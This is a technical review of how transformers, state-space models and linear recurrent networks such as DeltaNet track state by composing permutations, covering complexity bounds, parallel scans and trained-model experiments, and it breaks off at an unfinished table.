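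The sentence "She put the key in the drawer" maps every possible location of the key to the drawer, so composing it with any earlier events gives the same map. Only the last sentence that moved the key matters. One attention lookup can find that sentence if every sentence that moves the key gets a high score and later ones score slightly higher than earlier ones. This works however many states there are. Ten objects in ten places have ten billion possible arrangements, compared with 120 for the five people in their rooms, but one lookup still answers a question about any one object.

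The description of a swap doesn't include the new locations. If Ann last swapped with Ben, she is now where Ben was before the swap, which depends on Ben's previous swap, and so on back to the start. In a random list, each swap has a 2/5 chance of involving the person being traced at that point, so tracing Ann back through 1,000 swaps takes about 400 lookups, each depending on the one before.

| Event | Type | What settles the current state |
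|---|---|---|
| "She put the key in the drawer" | Overwrite | The last sentence that moved the key |
| "He switched the lamp off" | Overwrite | The last "on" or "off" |
| "She turned the card over" | Toggle | Whether the number of turns is odd or even |
| "He pressed the lamp's only button" | Toggle | Whether the number of presses is odd or even |
| "Ann and Ben swapped rooms" | Swap | A chain of earlier swaps |
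| "The captains exchanged shirts" | Swap | A chain of earlier exchanges |

Overwriting is this easy only if the new value appears in the sentence itself. It does in the program line `a = 3`, but `a = c` copies a value that the reader has to find elsewhere. With a spare variable, copying can even produce swaps. The lines `t = a`, `a = c` and `c = t`, run in that order, exchange `a` and `c`, although each line erases a value. The chess moves use empty squares the way these lines use `t`. Difficulty therefore depends on how long the chains of copying are. If no chain in a program has more than three links, tracking it takes only about three successive lookups.

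### Stories as tests of language models

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced a test with seven boxes that hold up to three objects each. The model is given a description of the contents and up to twelve operations, such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3", and has to complete a sentence like "Box 3 contains". Kim and Schuster had found that an earlier test, used by Belinda Li and colleagues in 2021, was too easy to pass without tracking anything. Li and colleagues had reported that a probe could recover the contents of beakers from a model's activations about 75% of the time. But most beakers were either unchanged since the start or empty, often because of an instruction to drain them. In the remaining 12.4% of cases, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

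GPT-3.5 could track the objects in the box test, but GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not. Kim and Schuster linked the difference to GPT-3.5's training on code, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported this with results from other models on the same test.

In the basic version of the test, each operation names the objects it moves and the boxes involved, and overwrites the objects' earlier locations. An object is therefore in Box 3 if the last operation that mentions it put it there. A circuit can check this for all objects at once, and Merrill and colleagues therefore note that this format is not NC1-complete.

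Kim and Schuster also tried the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which does not name the objects. This small change makes the general problem as hard as S5. With five full boxes and a sixth empty one, you can swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2 by moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 6, those of Box 2 to Box 1, and then those of Box 6 to Box 2. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) introduced a harder test in which every move is worded this way and only half the boxes contain objects, so each object goes through more operations.

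More recent work has lowered the estimate of how large a model must be to follow overwrites. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested models of many sizes and 48 people on short, readable stories about characters picking up and putting down objects. When people chose between possible locations, their accuracy fell from 89% for one object in one place to 76% for three objects moving among three places. Models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, and two models with about 70 billion were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty.

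These results are not directly comparable with the box test. Drożdż and Heilbron's small models only had to give the correct location a higher probability than a wrong one, whereas Kim and Schuster required models to list a box's full contents. The stories also contain no swaps, so high scores on them are not evidence that a model can compose permutations.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how models solve the box test, mainly with CodeLlama-13B. They trained linear probes on its activations just before the answer. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time. Probes that predicted which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects that the text had mentioned. The model apparently gathers the relevant facts once it reaches the question,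 rather than updating a record of all the boxes as it reads.

The researchers also found that the model handles "Remove the jar from Box 2" by marking the word "jar" in that sentence, which makes the model less likely to name a jar in any box. In the original test each object exists only once, so this works. Tang and colleagues then wrote cases where it should fail. When there was a pill in each of two boxes and the text removed one, CodeLlama-13B also left out the other pill in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the mark restored the missing pill in about three quarters of these failures. When the text removed an object and later put it in a box again, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1%.

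Tang and colleagues suspect that models work this way because the operations name the objects they move. This method has no obvious equivalent for swaps, where the sentence describing Ann's move does not mention her new room.

BIG-Bench Hard does test swaps. Suzgun and colleagues selected its 23 tasks in 2022 because earlier models had not beaten the average human rater on them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the benchmark's "Tracking Shuffled Objects" task, in which each problem has as many swaps as people. Everyone takes part in at least one swap, and no pair swaps twice in a row. The versions have three, five and seven people, so even the longest has only seven swaps. A network with dozens of layers could apply these one at a time, so the early failures cannot be due to the depth limit. With written reasoning, OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater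 on 17 of the 23 tasks, and the best models have since scored close to perfect on many of them. By November 2026, a few models could solve even Lee's 1,000-swap documents by reasoning in writing.

### Learning permutations from code traces

Siems and colleagues used their records of Python sessions to test whether networks can learn to compose permutations from next-symbol prediction alone. The commands rearrange five variables. Each print shows only part of the result, because if it showed all five values, a network could predict later output without using anything before that print.

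Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, was first fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands were swaps, the model did well if a print followed each command, but its accuracy fell as the gap between prints grew to four commands. Frequent prints also reward simply copying the latest value. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model did not learn the task.

Siems and colleagues then trained three networks of about 280 million parameters from scratch. Training started with sessions of eight commands and a print after each, and ended with sessions of 64 commands and a print after every eighth. One network was a transformer. The other two were versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, and differed only in whether their update could swap two stored values. Only the version that could swap values learned the task. It did so in all five training runs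 and remained accurate on sessions of 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth.

The network's success depended on one of its 144 recurrent units, called heads. That head almost always used the setting that makes exchanges possible. Preventing exchanges in it sharply reduced accuracy, while doing so in any other head had no effect.

The depth theorem does not by itself explain the transformer's failure. Combining 128 permutations in pairs takes seven rounds, and the transformer had 18 layers, so it may have had enough layers for a solution that training did not find.

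In their Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the programs checked the variables' values instead of printing them. A linear recurrent network that could make exchanges stayed nearly perfect at every length tested, while a transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without the ability to make exchanges, the recurrent network scored 21% after 64 updates and 22% after 128, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five values.

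They also tested programs that rearrange five variables and then use one of them to look up an entry in a long list. The transformer had trouble rearranging the variables, and the recurrent network had trouble remembering the list. Only a hybrid with both kinds of layer remained nearly perfect. Real programs often combine the two operations, so an architecture that can compose permutations but can't recall a long list may still fail to follow them.

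### When the text hides some of the changes

Real code also differs from these sessions because a reader often cannot tell what a line did. Siems and colleagues give the example of a line that swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The predictor then needs a belief state over the possible arrangements. When a later print rules out some arrangements, the predictor has to divide the remaining probabilities by their total.

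That division is not a linear operation, so a linear recurrent network cannot do it as part of its update. It can postpone the division until it produces an output, but then the stored numbers keep shrinking. Suppose `a`, `b` and `c` hold 1, 2 and 3. The program swaps `b` and `c` with probability 1/2 and then prints `b`. The print rules out one of the two arrangements and leaves the other with a stored value of 1/2, although its true probability is now 1. After another such round the value is 1/4, and after 25 rounds it is zero in 16-bit half precision. A non-linear network can avoid this by rescaling its numbers after every print.

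The network could instead store a separate probability for each value in each variable. A print then sets the corresponding entry back to 1, and if the program regularly prints every variable, the numbers stay large enough. But in the example, the program never prints `c`. If `b` keeps showing 2, the entry for 3 in `c` halves each time, just as before. If `b` then shows 3, the entry for the value now in `c` goes back up to 1/2. With fair coin flips, 25 identical prints in a row are very unlikely, so this encoding fails only on rare sequences.

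Siems and colleagues present these constructions as strong evidence that hidden changes favour non-linear recurrence, but they report no experiment comparing trained linear and non-linear networks on such programs. Their argument also covers only these two ways of storing beliefs.

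## Computing states in parallel instead of step by step

A transformer with too few layers to apply the swaps one at a time can instead combine neighbouring swaps, then combine the results in a tree. The same kind of tree shows that NC1 circuits can simulate every finite automaton. A parallel scan extends the tree to give the state after every symbol, not just the last.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

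Suppose the five people again start in rooms 1 to 5, and the document lists eight swaps: Ann and Cara, Cara and Eve, Ann and Ben, Dev and Eve, Ben and Cara, Ann and Dev, Cara and Dev, Ann and Eve. Each row of the table gives the combined effect of a block of swaps. After the block, each person is in the room that the person listed under their name occupied just before it.

| Round | Swaps | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
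|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Cara | Ben | Eve | Dev | Ann |
| 1 | 3–4 | Ben | Ann | Cara | Eve | Dev |
| 1 | 5–6 | Dev | Cara | Ben | Ann | Eve |
| 1 | 7–8 | Eve | Ben | Dev | Cara | Ann |
| 2 | 1–4 | Ben | Cara | Eve | Ann | Dev |
| 2 | 5–8 | Eve | Cara | Ann | Ben | Dev |
| 3 | 1–8 | Dev | Eve | Ben | Cara | Ann |

Combining two rows starts with the later one. Swaps 5–8 put Ann in the room that Eve had before swap 5, and swaps 1–4 had put Eve in Dev's original room. So Ann finishes in Dev's original room, room 4. In the last row, Ben is in room 5, Cara in 2, Dev in 3 and Eve in 1. Applying the swaps one at a time gives the same arrangement.

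The table shows only the blocks needed for the final arrangement. In a full scan, all positions combine blocks at the same time. In the first round, each position combines its own swap with the previous one. In the second, it combines its product with the product two places back, and in the third with the one four places back. After l rounds, each position holds the product of the last 2ˡ swaps, or of all the swaps so far if there are fewer. Ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps, which is enough for the longest documents in Lee's tests. They take 9,217 compositions, compared with 1,023 when going step by step, but a transformer processes every position in every layer anyway.

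The intermediate results are maps from earlier states to later ones, not states. The row for swaps 5–8 is not enough to determine which room anybody is in, because that also depends on the first four swaps. Only a block that begins with the first swap determines an arrangement, so after two rounds positions 1 to 4 have their arrangements and positions 5 to 8 still have only maps.

### Shortcuts for automata

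Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can run this scan. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length T. They look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially, to exclude networks that store every answer.

Their first theorem gives such a shortcut for every finite automaton, using log₂ T layers (rounded up). Each position stores its map as a list of where each state leads. In layer l, one attention head copies the list at the current position and another copies the list 2ˡ⁻¹ places back. Positions are encoded as points on a circle, so looking back a fixed distance is a rotation by a fixed angle. The layer's small network then composes the two lists.

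For an automaton with |Q| states, each position needs a vector of 2|Q| + 2 numbers. Recording who is in room 2 takes five states, so ten layers and 12 numbers per position are enough for 1,024 swaps. The theorem provides a different network for each T, so it does not contradict the limit on fixed-depth networks.

Their second theorem shows that for solvable automata, the number of layers depends on the automaton but not on T. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes cascade of memory units and counters, each of which takes one layer. In a memory unit, attention looks up the latest write, just as it can find the last sentence that moved the key. In a counter, attention weights all positions equally, and the small network turns the resulting average into a count and takes the remainder.

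Liu and colleagues' example of a small solvable group can be pictured as a robot on a ring of four squares, numbered 0 to 3. The robot starts on square 0, facing clockwise, and obeys two commands, "advance" and "reverse". As with the triangular card, two rounds of counting are enough:

| Command | Reversals so far | Direction | Signed step | Sum of steps, modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0 | + | +1 | 1 |
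| Advance | 0 | + | +1 | 2 |
| Reverse | 1 | − | 0 | 2 |
| Advance | 1 | − | −1 | 1 |
| Reverse | 2 | + | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 3 | − | 0 | 1 |
| Advance | 3 | − | −1 | 0 |

The last column gives the robot's square. Each round of counting covers all rows at once, so the number of layers needed doesn't grow with the number of commands.

The small network in this counter finds the remainder by looking up the total in a table with an entry for every possible total, so its width grows with T and each length needs a new network. The later paper *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that, for any prime, one eight-layer transformer with log precision can count modulo that prime at every input length. This holds for idealised attention that averages over all positions tied for the highest score. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the word problems that such transformers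 can solve are exactly the solvable ones.

Constant depth is not always better in practice than a parallel scan. In Liu and colleagues' general bound for solvable automata, the number of layers can grow slightly faster than the square of the number of states, and the width can grow doubly exponentially. A scan of 100 events takes only seven layers, whether or not the group is solvable.

Some automata have much shorter shortcuts than the general theorem provides. Suppose a character moves left or right along a row of squares and stays put when it walks into a wall. Liu and colleagues showed that two layers are enough to track its position on a row of any length. The first layer adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the character was at a wall, because only the moves since then affect where it is now.

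### What training finds

The theorems show that shortcuts exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the network had to give the automaton's state after each symbol. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise. The table gives the percentage of correct states on new sequences for six of the automata, from the best of 20 runs.

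| Automaton | States | 2 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 2 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Row of nine squares with walls | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A4 | 12 | 35.4 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | 24 | 17.6 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| A5 | 60 | 23.1 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S5 | 120 | 11.8 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

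With enough layers, at least one run on every automaton, including S5, exceeded 99% accuracy. At this length, solvability did not predict which groups were easy to learn. A5 is not solvable, but the networks learned it with fewer layers than the solvable groups A4 and S4. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the labels for a larger group carry more information. The groups also had different sets of moves, with three for A5 and eight for S5.

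In the six-layer result for A5, some layers must have combined more than two products at a time. Combining products only in pairs covers 64 moves in six layers, which is enough to determine the state at only the first 64 positions, but the network was right at 98.8% of the 100 positions.

Training was also unreliable. With eight layers, the median run got 84.9% on the light switch and 37.6% on S5. A 16-layer transformer could still learn S5 when part of the state was hidden. It saw only one entry of the permutation after each move, and learned to predict that entry with 99.6% accuracy on sequences of 40 moves. Hiding the labels altogether at most positions was more harmful, lowering the transformer's accuracy on S5 but not that of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network with a non-linear update.

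Liu and colleagues also looked at the attention weights of a four-layer network trained on the row with walls. A head in the first layer spread its attention evenly, which is how a network would add up the moves. Heads in the last layer attended to the most recent visit to a wall and ignored everything before it, as in the two-layer construction. The researchers do not claim the network implements their construction exactly.

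### Where learned shortcuts fail

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the light switch task with sequences of 40 symbols, in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. The transformers did well on new sequences of the same kind. When the researchers changed the proportion of ones but kept the length the same, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply, while an LSTM made no mistakes.

One would expect these errors from a network that counts the ones and looks up whether the total is odd. Only about one in 11 million random sequences of 40 fair bits contains 36 or more ones, and no training run in the study used more than 5 million sequences, so the network's training data probably never included such a total. A two-state automaton never computes the total, so an unusual total cannot cause it to make an error.

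Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than 40 symbols, partly because the network had not been trained on the later positions. Shifting the position numbers at random during training reduced the errors but did not remove them. Liu and colleagues removed them by having the transformer write down each state and favour recent symbols in its attention. This makes the transformer work step by step, so it loses the speed of the shortcut.

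In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how far a transformer can follow permutations in A5 in a single pass. They gave it the correct running product at every position during training, so a lack of feedback could not explain the errors. A two-layer network tracked the product for about 8 permutations, a four-layer network for about 30, and an eight-layer network for about 110. For the two smaller networks, the limit stayed about the same regardless of input length.

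A scan that combines permutations in pairs would reach 4, 16 and 256 permutations at these depths. The two smaller networks did better, and the largest did worse. Doubling the number of layers multiplied the reach by a little less than four, whereas in a scan it squares the reach. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, and the longest inputs had only 128 permutations, but the results don't suggest that deeper networks learn the full scan.

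Training can also fail to find a constant-depth shortcut that exists. He and colleagues tested four-layer networks on a solvable group with 60 elements that combines A4 with addition modulo 5. On lists of 128 elements, their accuracy was 1/4. A network would get this score by working out the part of the answer that does not depend on order and then guessing among the four remaining possibilities. On addition modulo 60, where order never matters, the networks kept full accuracy.

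StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, has tasks with up to 64,000 updates. Transformers trained directly on its hardest level, which includes swaps, failed even at the lengths they trained on. On the easiest level, where a variable never changes once it has a value, they learned the task at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues' success with S5 at length 100 therefore does not carry over to every training set-up.

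### Two mechanisms in trained language models

Li and colleagues looked inside small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to learn how they compose permutations, which accuracy alone does not reveal. In most experiments they started with Pythia-160M, which had already trained on ordinary text. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects and another million of five, used 90% of them for training, and had the model predict the state after every permutation.

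They compared the trained models with four possible algorithms:

- The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer.
- The parallel algorithm finds every state in a fixed number of layers. A method of this kind is known for three objects, and for five objects none exists unless TC0 equals NC1.
- The associative algorithm is the parallel scan.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the state is an even or odd permutation, which only requires counting the odd permutations so far. This rules out half of the states. A scan then determines the rest.

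Each algorithm should leave a recognisable pattern inside the model. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the state and its parity from the activations at each layer. They also patched activations, using pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation and so ended in different states. While the model processed one sequence, they replaced its activations at one layer, from the first position up to some position t, with those from the other sequence. The answer should change only if the information about the first permutation is still somewhere in those positions at that layer and has not already moved to later ones.

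In the eight-swap example, the first swap affects the final answer through position 1 at the start, position 2 after one round, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. So with a scan, the stretch of activations that has to be replaced doubles with each layer.

| Algorithm | Number of states a probe can read at layer l | Positions to replace at layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About l | About the first l |
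| Parallel | All, from a fixed layer on | Only the first before that layer, all after it |
| Associative | About 2ˡ | About the first 2ˡ |
| Parity-associative | About 2ˡ, but the parity of every state from an early layer on | About the first 2ˡ if the two final states have the same parity; otherwise all, once the model has computed the parity |

Every model that learned the task well enough to analyse showed either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, for three objects as well as five. Probing and patching always gave the same result for a given model. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. They also found no fully parallel solution, even for three objects, where such a solution needs only two rounds of counting.

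Attention patterns supported the distinction between parity-associative and associative models. Some early heads in the parity-associative models attended mainly to odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model. In the associative models, attention formed a rough tree, connecting positions farther apart in successive layers.

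Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In the associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell at the same length, while the parity-associative models still predicted parity correctly at lengths where they got the full state wrong. The associative models were generally more accurate on longer sequences. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on gradually longer sequences. When all five had learned to track 25 permutations but had not yet trained on 50, the two that turned out to be associative could already track 50 and the other three could not.

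The mechanism a model learned depended more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, whether or not they had trained on text first. Pythia models usually learned the associative one if they had trained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data sometimes produced different mechanisms.

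The difference appeared early in training. Parity-associative models learned to get the parity right over the whole sequence before they learned the exact states. Associative models improved on both together, and tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss.

Li and colleagues could steer this choice for three objects by adding an earlier stage of training. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to become parity-associative, even Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. In another version, models that started from random weights first learned to predict the next symbol in documents made up of permutations, with each document favouring some permutations over others. These models always became associative. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no such effect, so the extra training alone did not cause the change.

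Each algorithm must produce the patterns listed for it in the table, but finding those patterns does not prove that a model uses the algorithm. Li and colleagues say that the exact mechanism is probably more complicated, and the trees in the attention patterns had redundant and crossing branches. They also leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary text.

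### Does a shortcut track the state?

A model that runs a scan can reasonably be said to track the state. It distinguishes all 120 arrangements, a probe can read the current one from its later layers, and Li and colleagues' patching shows that the partial products affect the answer. A correct scan and a correct step-by-step simulation give the same answer for where Ann is after 80 swaps. The information claim doesn't require a predictor to work out the arrangement after swap 79 before the one after swap 80.

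The argument against counting a parallel scan as state tracking is that it does not compute each state from the one before. In a scan of sixteen swaps, position 9 holds the product of swaps 2–9 after three rounds, and the fourth round combines this with swap 1. It never uses the finished arrangement at position 8. If an experimenter overwrote that arrangement after the third round, the answer after swap 8 would change, and so would the answer after swap 16, which combines swaps 1–8 with swaps 9–16, but the seven answers in between would stay the same. In an automaton, changing the state after swap 8 changes every later state.

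An ideal scan therefore meets only part of the causal condition set out earlier. Overwriting the arrangement changes the immediate answer, but the change does not carry over to the next swap. Li and colleagues did not test this, and a trained model may not follow the ideal scan closely enough to behave this way.

In a related criticism, Mozer and colleagues describe such solutions as computing the state in one step from the starting state and all the events, instead of repeatedly updating it. The finished state appears only in deep layers, so the shallower layers cannot use it when the model reads the next event.

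Training experiments also suggest that transformers do not merge equivalent histories as recurrent networks do. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), recurrent networks that learned to report parity after each bit gradually came to use the same internal vectors for histories that require the same future answers. A one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging in its internal vectors, although a similar pattern appeared in its attention weights.

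A parallel scan also differs from an automaton in having a fixed limit on length. An automaton whose transitions are all correct is correct on documents of any length. A scan that combines permutations in pairs, one round per layer, can cover at most 1,024 swaps with ten layers, so it can fail on swap 1,025 even if it composes every pair perfectly.

That limit comes from the fixed number of layers, not from the scan. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) builds the scan into the architecture and uses a one-layer transformer to combine neighbouring blocks, so longer inputs get more rounds of combining. On S5, the resulting model kept a very low error rate on sequences much longer than its training sequences, and did far better than GPT-2 and Mamba.

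## State-space models and the recurrent networks that escape the limit

Unlike GPT-2, Mamba carries a vector from one symbol to the next, so it might seem able to update the arrangement after every swap. Its weakness on S5 comes from its restricted update,

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

in which Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. If the state starts at zero, substituting the formula into itself gives, after three symbols,

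h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃.

After t symbols, the state is the sum over j from 1 to t of

(AₜAₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼxⱼ.

Every later transition matrix thus multiplies each input's contribution. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a parallel scan can compute all these products, which makes training fast on long texts. An ordinary recurrent network applies a non-linear function after every step, so its formula does not unroll into a sum. Mamba applies its non-linear functions to a layer's output, outside the recurrence.

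### Why the S4 model and Mamba stay in TC0

Merrill and colleagues showed that how hard a layer is to compute depends on its matrix products. Circuits with counting gates can add the terms of the sum in constant depth. If they can also compute each product in constant depth, the layer is in TC0, and so is a stack of any fixed number of such layers.

The S4 model, unrelated to the permutation group S4, uses the same matrix A for every symbol, so every product of these matrices is a power of A. TC0 circuits can compute powers of a matrix of fixed size.

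Mamba's matrix changes with the symbol but is always diagonal, so its entries off the main diagonal are all zero. Multiplying two diagonal matrices multiplies their matching entries, so a diagonal of (2, 3) times a diagonal of (5, 7) gives (10, 21). A product of a thousand such matrices is therefore a few separate products of a thousand numbers, which TC0 circuits can also compute.

Diagonal matrices commute, so their product is the same in any order. This makes them a poor match for permutations, although the state keeps some information about order because each input is multiplied only by later matrices. Changing coordinates doesn't help, because if every matrix has the form WDₜW⁻¹ with the same W and a diagonal Dₜ, each W⁻¹ cancels the next W, leaving a diagonal matrix between W and W⁻¹.

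The argument fails for general matrices. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column, so a constant-depth method for multiplying general matrices would solve the S5 word problem.

Like the proof for transformers, this one assumes log precision. It also assumes that the unrolled sum gives the same result as the step-by-step update, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when every step is rounded. An earlier claim that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network is consistent with the theorem, because that claim relied on an unlimited number of layers.

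### Three groups of sixty elements

Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction on the three groups of 60 elements described earlier: addition modulo 60 (Z60), the solvable group A4 × Z5, and A5. They trained each network to give the running product at every position in increasingly long lists. For each length, they recorded the fewest layers the network needed to get more than 90% of new lists entirely right.

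An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer for all three groups at every length tested. The transformer, the S4 model and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew, for both A5 and A4 × Z5. On these two groups, the transformer needed at least as many layers as the two state-space models, and often more.

The theorem predicts the result for A5 but not the one for A4 × Z5, whose word problem is in TC0. Merrill and colleagues suggested that either these architectures cannot express a constant-depth solution or training does not find it. For transformers, the later construction for solvable groups with idealised attention favours the second explanation.

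In the same experiment, Merrill and colleagues modified the S4 model so that each symbol selects its own unrestricted matrix, which lets one layer simulate any automaton. To do this, the state vector has a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 everywhere else, and each symbol's matrix moves the 1 to the position of the next state. The modified model also learned all three groups with one layer. The researchers started training with matrices close to the identity, so that the network initially tended to keep its state.

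The update is still linear, so a scan can compute it in logarithmic depth. A network can therefore compose permutations with a linear recurrence, as long as its matrices are neither fixed nor all diagonal in the same coordinates. But unrestricted matrices require a lot of computation, and most later work is on matrices that require less but are still expressive enough.

### Letting a number change sign

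The smallest repair is for the light switch, which is a parity task. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a recurrence that computes parity with a single number, h, which starts at 0. The update leaves h unchanged on a 0, and on a 1 it multiplies h by −1 and adds 1, giving 1 − h. The input 01101 produces 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

Mamba's update cannot do this because it only multiplies by positive numbers. Suppose each 1 multiplies h by 0.5 and adds 1. A string of ones then gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. These values approach 2 until rounding makes consecutive ones identical. If the factor is 1, h counts the ones, but in 16-bit half precision 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. In both cases the network eventually has the same state after an odd number of ones as after an even number.

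The general result uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that stay on the same line. A negative eigenvalue reverses the vector. Sarrof and colleagues had proved that diagonal networks with fixed precision and no negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity at every length. Grazzi and colleagues extended this to all linear recurrent networks, showing that computing parity at every length requires at least one layer whose matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

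This theorem also applies to A4 × Z5. A4 contains an element that swaps the first two objects and the last two, and applying it twice undoes it. If we encode each 1 as this element and each 0 as the identity, the final product gives the parity of the number of 1s. Mamba with fixed precision therefore cannot solve A4 × Z5 at every length, so training alone doesn't explain its failure there. The same argument works for addition modulo 60, where adding 30 twice gives 0.

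Grazzi and colleagues allowed eigenvalues between −1 and 1 instead of only between 0 and 1. They trained diagonal networks on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256. The networks were perfect with the new range but did no better than guessing with the old one.

Counting modulo 3 requires more than negative numbers on a diagonal, though, because flipping a sign only alternates between two values. Cycling through three values requires an update that mixes at least two numbers, such as a rotation by a third of a turn.

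### A swap is a reflection

DeltaNet, which predates this work, has an update that mixes the numbers in the state with little compute. Its matrix is I − βvvᵀ, where I is the identity, v is a unit vector and β is a number. The layer computes v and β from the current symbol. The matrix changes only the part of the state that lies along v. Setting β = 0 leaves that part unchanged, β = 1 removes it, and β = 2 reverses its sign, which makes the update a reflection.

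Suppose the state holds three values, h = (a, b, c), and v = (1, −1, 0)/√2. Then vᵀh = (a − b)/√2, so 2vvᵀh = (a − b, b − a, 0). Subtracting this from h gives

(a − (a − b), b − (b − a), c) = (b, a, c).

The reflection swaps the first two values and leaves the third unchanged. The matrix I − 2vvᵀ has the rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the same v turns (a, b, c) into ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2, c), and no later update can recover which value was where. The eigenvalue along v is 1 − β, so allowing β up to 2 lets the eigenvalue reach −1, which makes swaps possible.

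One DeltaNet layer with this change can track which room each of the five people is in. If earlier layers bring together the two names in each line, the layer needs a vector of five numbers and one reflection per line. In exact arithmetic, it stays correct for any number of swaps.

### How many reflections five objects need

A symbol that stands for an arbitrary permutation may require several swaps at once. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies several matrices of the form I − βvvᵀ for each symbol. With m matrices per symbol, one layer can compose permutations that each move at most m + 1 objects, so S5 needs four matrices per symbol.

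Four reflections are enough because, as with the coin trades, any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps. Three are not enough for a five-cycle. A reflection leaves every vector perpendicular to v unchanged, so three reflections acting on five numbers leave at least a two-dimensional set of vectors unchanged. But a five-cycle leaves a vector unchanged only if all five numbers are equal, and those vectors form a one-dimensional set.

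Some groups can be encoded with fewer reflections. Every rotation in three-dimensional space is a product of two reflections. The 24 rotations of a cube permute its four long diagonals in every possible way, so two reflections per symbol are enough for permutations of four objects. In their study of code traces, Siems and colleagues mention a one-layer network with two reflections per symbol that learned this task. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron form the group A5, so two reflections are enough for A5 as well. Whether a group is solvable therefore doesn't determine how many reflections it needs.

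Extra layers can partly replace extra reflections. Siems and colleagues proved that two DeltaNet layers can track the rotations and flips of any regular polygon, including the triangular card. In their experiments with lists of 128 permutations, however, networks with one reflection per symbol needed three layers to learn the permutations of three objects, while networks with two reflections per symbol needed only one.

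### Other matrices that keep their form

Reflections are convenient for permutations, but an automaton can also merge states, as the lamp's "on" button does. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) introduces PD-SSM, in which each transition matrix is the product of a diagonal matrix and a matrix with a single 1 in each column. Each column of the second matrix sends one state to its next state, so that matrix is a transition table. One layer can simulate any automaton, and in the worst case the model could not do this with a smaller state.

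Multiplying two PD-SSM matrices gives another matrix with at most one nonzero entry per column, so a scan never has to handle a full matrix. Producing the matrices is the resource-intensive step, because the layer builds each one from a learned collection of full matrices. According to *Flash PD-SSM* (2026), the memory this takes grows with the length of the text times the square of the state size. If the length and the state size are both 1,000, that is a billion numbers.

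In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a transition matrix made of a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one term, like DeltaNet's vvᵀ. In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve some of the hardest problems in PNC1, a class that contains NC1, but no problems outside PNC1.

### What each update costs

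| Update | Example | What one layer can track | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
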